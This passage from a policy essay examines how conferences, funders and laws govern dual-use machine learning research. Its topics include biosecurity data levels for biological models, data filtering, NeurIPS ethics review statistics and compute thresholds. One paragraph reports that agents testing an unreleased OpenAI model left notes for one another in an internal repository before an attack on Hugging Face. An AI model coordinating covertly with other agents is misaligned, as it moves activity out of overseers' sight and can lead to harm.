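The comparison with biosecurity works much better for AI models that handle biological data. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) take each category of dangerous experiment that biologists have identified and look for corresponding abilities in AI models. For experiments that help a virus escape immunity, the corresponding ability is designing variants that the immune system fails to recognise. This ability was the only one of their examples that scientists had fully achieved and validated when the paper appeared.

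These categories keep their original meaning, unlike the ones Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote for language models. Transmissibility still refers to how a pathogen spreads, and the possible victims are still living things. A model that predicts the weather or writes contracts falls outside every category, as do many models of proteins.

Pannu and colleagues want developers to test models for abilities instead of checking them against a list of pathogens, partly because biologists can now move parts of one organism into another. Tests should begin with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because toxins and diseases that don't spread can also kill many people but do more limited damage.

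Developers would run the tests before releasing a model. Before testing, they would also decide which result would be unacceptable and how they would respond, so that they couldn't move the threshold after seeing the score. They might restrict access to approved users, remove some knowledge from the model, or submit it to a government assessment of its risks and benefits.

Making the tests accurate is harder, because testers can't safely make a dangerous design to see whether it works. The American government has asked for tests that use harmless substitutes, but a model's skill with those may not exactly match its skill with dangerous pathogens. More than 100 people, many of them academic developers of such models, have promised to evaluate their systems before release, but their statement doesn't define which abilities count as dangerous.

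Tests of ability also keep working when training methods improve. A 2023 executive order, which the next administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, mainly on biological sequences. More efficient training would have let some developers stay below that limit. A test would still detect a dangerous ability in the finished model, however little compute was used to train it.

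### A narrow band of pathogen data

Tests come after training, when a developer may already have published a model or lost control of a copy. Bloomfield and colleagues propose acting earlier, by restricting some of the training data. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
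|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
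| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Prior screening, with the strictest security |

One proposal for the upper levels is to use trusted research environments, which some health researchers already use for patient records. Scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. An approved vaccine researcher could still train a model on the data without having a copy.

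The restrictions would cover only newly created data, so public data would stay public. They would not apply to a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when quick sharing could save lives. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Pannu says that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Axios reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but according to the paper, they endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of Asilomar.

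The division of responsibilities closely follows biosecurity's model. The investigator would classify the data before collecting them, a local committee would check the classification, and a new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments. This arrangement suits pathogen data because the data come from identifiable experiments on particular viruses, often in laboratories that already have safety committees. The board would still have to specify which virus families and what quantities of data belong at each level, since the current categories are preliminary.

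There is also good evidence that training data affect specific abilities. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting the effects of mutations, but kept most of their performance on other proteins. The effect was strongest for viruses that infect people, and it grew with model size.

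Filtering may also work for language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that it could prevent them from learning dangerous biological knowledge, although they could still use such information when given it, for instance through a search tool. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein study, describes filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable, because further training can restore what a model lost. Anyone undoing the filter this way needs suitable training data, which strengthens the case for controlling the data as well as the models.

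A complementary approach is to control who can use the finished tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes NTI's January proposal to base access to a biological AI tool on the tool's level of risk. This works while a provider keeps the model on its own computers. Once someone publishes the weights, the only remaining obstacles to misuse are the scarcity of dangerous data and the difficulty of laboratory work.

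### Why an optimiser can't be restricted in the same way

An optimiser works equally well on level 0 and level 4 data, and it has no equivalent of the viral part that Maiwald and colleagues could remove.

Restrictions on data and models therefore provide some of the protection that people might want from restrictions on methods. If a criminal group has the optimiser but can't get the data, cheaper training won't help it much. Bloomfield and colleagues make the related argument that controls on data may be especially valuable because computing and code are widely available, while producing biological data is expensive and takes expertise. Because the optimiser makes training even cheaper, it strengthens the case for protecting the most dangerous data.

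Some general methods could undermine this protection. The five levels are based on the assumption that a model needs detailed laboratory measurements to learn what makes a virus dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive, and that their framework would need revision if models could learn enough from such limited data. An optimiser that saves only compute doesn't change how much data a model needs, but an equally general method that let models learn the same things from a tenth of the data could make data at the lower levels much more dangerous. Its developers might not know about this effect on virology, but a Pathogen Data Board could test for it and move the affected data to a higher level.

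## What conferences, funders and laws now ask of machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers have some duties, but they don't face the attestations and outside panels that American biologists do. Conferences ask authors about the consequences of their finished papers. A few funders ask similar questions before a project starts, and governments regulate the companies that train and release powerful models. The university team that invented the optimiser could meet nearly all of these demands with a few sentences.

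### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS first required authors to write a broader impact statement covering the good and bad consequences of their work for society. The organisers also warned in the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds however good the science was.

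From the start, the organisers let authors write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. *More than 10k scientific papers were retracted in 2023*, on Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the FAQ that gave this advice. The exemption for generic optimisers in today's checklist is therefore a narrower version of that earlier exemption.

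In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020), Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed researchers about broader impact statements. Of those who had submitted papers, more than 75% believed that nobody considered the statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

The organisers also set up a small ethics review. According to their account, quoted by the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), 22 ethics reviewers were available to assess papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. Only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions qualified. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds, as Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Liu and colleagues write that such rejections became possible only in 2021, but they may be thinking of a separate rule that a paper could not be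 rejected solely for a poor impact statement.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with the checklist, and most authors stopped writing statements. Liu and colleagues found a discussion of societal impact in 32.9% of that year's accepted papers. In their sample of 231 statements, 36% discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked about harms. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% had put one into practice. Another 7.8% said that theoretical work has no impact on society. That may be true of a proof about an idealised training rule that nobody uses, but it isn't true of the optimiser, which makes real training cheaper.

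### How a paper reaches an ethics reviewer

An ethics review normally begins when a technical reviewer, or the area chair who supervises a group of reviewers, flags a paper. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and suggest changes, and the authors can reply. Only the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

*A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the first attempt to review the ethics of submissions on a large scale. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that their authors made changes, and all of the authors did so. The chairs rejected one paper because its authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in time.

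The flags were inconsistent. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, or 7% of the 42 flagged by at least one committee. Ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. When two of them examined the same paper, they differed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue.

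More guidance didn't solve the problem immediately. At NeurIPS 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category of concern, and the chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). The chairs also looked for papers that reviewers had missed by searching for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", which a paper on an optimiser would be unlikely to contain.

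The overall rate of flags has stayed low. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers out of 13,321, or 3.8%, compared with 4.4% the year before. Most categories concern matters such as biased data, privacy and consent. The category closest to misuse, "inappropriate potential applications and impact", accounted for 76 of the 12,345 main-track papers, about 0.6%. The chairs interpreted the falling rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but because reviewers flag papers so inconsistently, it could also mean that they had become less inclined to do so.

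### The current rules at three conferences

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to follow a code of ethics and complete the checklist, but not to write a separate section on impact. Under the code, authors should consider foreseeable ways people could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill". NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, a rule that depends on purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It can withdraw a paper's publication status if it later discovers a violation. But in its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says the review isn't meant to punish anyone and that rejections are rare. In past cases, it invited authors to revise their work and try again.

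The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires an impact statement, but it supplies a stock version for authors to copy, which says the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may use it, but reviewers can flag a paper that does. ICML's *Research Ethics* adds that authors needn't deal comprehensively with risks from "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". That passage doesn't quite fit the optimiser, because it is foreseeable in general terms that harmful models would become cheaper to train, but the stock statement would probably be enough.

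At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), authors must confirm that they have read and will follow a code of ethics. For the 2027 conference, they must also include a statement about their use of AI tools, but an ethics statement is optional. ICLR releases submissions to the public, including those it rejects, so rejecting a paper because its method is too dangerous would not keep the method private.

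All three conferences also let authors post a paper online before or during review, so thousands of people may have read about the optimiser before a reviewer does. The most demanding requirement on its authors favours openness, because NeurIPS expects them to provide enough information for other researchers to reproduce the results. Those researchers would mainly need the update rule.

### What researchers think they should share

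In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. They contacted 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. A majority (59%) agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing, but only 20% agreed strongly.

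The respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. While 84% said that researchers must share a high-level description of the methods every time, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most respondents therefore supported some review, but they most wanted to keep the methods open, which are what the optimiser's developers contribute.

Researchers gave these answers seven years ago, before chatbots were in wide use. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Most wanted society to prioritize safety research more, but respondents disagreed on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A norm against publishing general methods would need much more agreement on that question.

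The Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, published six recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asked individual researchers to say more in their papers about the consequences of their work, and research leaders to look for possible harms earlier and commend staff who found them. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to examine riskier papers separately, which NeurIPS already did in some form.

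The Partnership on AI acknowledged that withholding research can be difficult. A team that keeps its training data private may be unable to publish at a conference that requires public data. A grant may require a team to publish everything, even if the team discovers a serious risk partway through the project. Researchers who hold back a discovery may also lose credit for it, because they cannot register an idea without publishing it. The researchers who developed the optimiser would face this last problem. The physicists who withheld fission papers in 1940 solved it by promising later publication with the original date, but machine learning conferences have no such scheme.

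The recommendations are voluntary, and the Partnership on AI has since focused more on finished models. In 2023 it published guidance on safely deploying foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It wrote the guidance mainly for the companies that provide these models.

### Questions before the grant

Conference rules apply at the end of a project, when researchers have already chosen their methods and have a result to publish. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a review that Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues designed at Stanford University to take place at the beginning of a project.

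Applicants to participating grant programmes write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may discuss changes with the applicants. They can't receive the money until they complete this process. Ashurst and colleagues note that applicants must consider who will be affected by the technology "once it leaves the lab".

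Bernstein and colleagues tested the process for a year with a large AI grant programme at Stanford. The journal version of their paper, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reports that 58% of the researchers surveyed felt the process had influenced the design of their project, and that all were willing to use it again. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, from 37% to 77%. The results show that researchers found the review tolerable and often useful, but not that it prevented any harm.

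If the university team had applied to such a programme, it would have had to discuss cheaper training before it had an optimiser to publish. The panel could have asked how the team would release an optimiser that produced a large gain, or whether the team would measure how the gain changed with scale.

Few researchers face a condition this strict. Ashurst and colleagues describe a framework from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, that asks researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act throughout a project. This is good advice, but it leaves researchers to judge how well they have followed it.

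### Laws that apply to models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The university team therefore has no duties under the Act when it invents, tests and publishes its optimiser. ICML tells authors to comply with the Act where it applies and lists banned practices, such as manipulating people or scoring their social behaviour, but these don't concern an optimiser because they are all uses of AI.

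The EU AI Act places duties on providers, the companies or people who put models on the market. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and under the original timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

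The optimiser could bring an equally capable model below this threshold, as it could with other compute limits. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing a systemic risk. It can also change the threshold, and the Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. European legislators therefore expected methods like this one and made the regulator responsible for responding to them.

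Providers must also keep technical documentation that covers their training methods and main design choices, and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A provider that used the optimiser would probably have to mention it there. But providers who release a model's weights under an open licence are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. If using the optimiser brought an open model below the threshold, the model's provider could avoid both the extra safety duties and the documentation duty.

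California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A university team testing an optimiser on small models falls far below both thresholds.

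*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the American federal government's voluntary framework, which leading AI companies agreed to in August. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before releasing it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials don't plan to publish the framework. It appears to leave out models with downloadable weights, so it would not cover the developer whose published model the extortionists adapted.

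Companies were reportedly told to submit models for review when the models are almost ready to launch, long after choosing an optimiser. During the review, a company's own employees would have limited access to the model, which could briefly slow the model's use in research on the next generation of training methods. The framework doesn't cover the methods themselves.

### Where California looks for liability

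On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

That claim is aimed at the company that trained the models, ran them and chose the safeguards. Many researchers elsewhere must have contributed to the methods behind those models, but they had no control over the tests. OpenAI was also much better placed to foresee trouble. Nolan reports that its security researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. If the state can show that staff could have noticed those notes in time, it will have evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the incident,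 which nobody could show of the inventor of an optimiser.

The court hasn't decided whether OpenAI is liable. Even if California wins, the ruling would do little to settle whether researchers are liable when a developer happened to use their methods.

### Sound policy or an omission

| Source of the duty | Who must act | What the optimiser's authors must do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Authors | Complete the checklist, explain briefly if they answer "no" on impact, and give enough detail to reproduce the results |
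| ICML 2026 | Authors | Include an impact statement, probably the stock one |
| ICLR 2027 | Authors | Accept the code of ethics |
| Stanford's review | Applicants for certain grants | Describe risks and precautions before receiving money |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of models and systems | Nothing, unless they also put a model or system on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Nothing |
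| US federal framework | Companies with closed frontier models, voluntarily | Nothing |

There is a good case for placing almost no duties on researchers who develop general methods. These methods are far from practical use, whereas a developer about to release a model can test it, restrict access to it or cancel the launch. The record of ethics review also gives little reason to expect more from conferences. If two committees rarely flag the same papers for problems as concrete as privacy or consent, they are unlikely to agree on which optimisers are dangerous.

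But this defence assumes that somebody will examine the risks at a later stage, and in several cases nobody has to. A developer could use the optimiser to train an open model just below the European threshold. In the United States, the same model would be far below California's threshold and apparently outside the federal framework. The researchers who created the optimiser would have told NeurIPS that their method was generic, and nobody would have been required to examine the model before its release. Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they do not cover the case in which a general method does most to spread a dangerous capability.

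Stricter rules for authors would be a poor way to close that gap, since authors don't know who will train such a model. Regulators could close more of it by testing open models and lowering compute thresholds as training becomes more efficient. To do that, they need to know how much compute new methods save and at what scale. This is easier to find out for published methods, because conferences already ask authors for careful measurements. For methods that companies keep private, the European documentation duty is one of the few ways regulators can find out, and American officials have no public equivalent.
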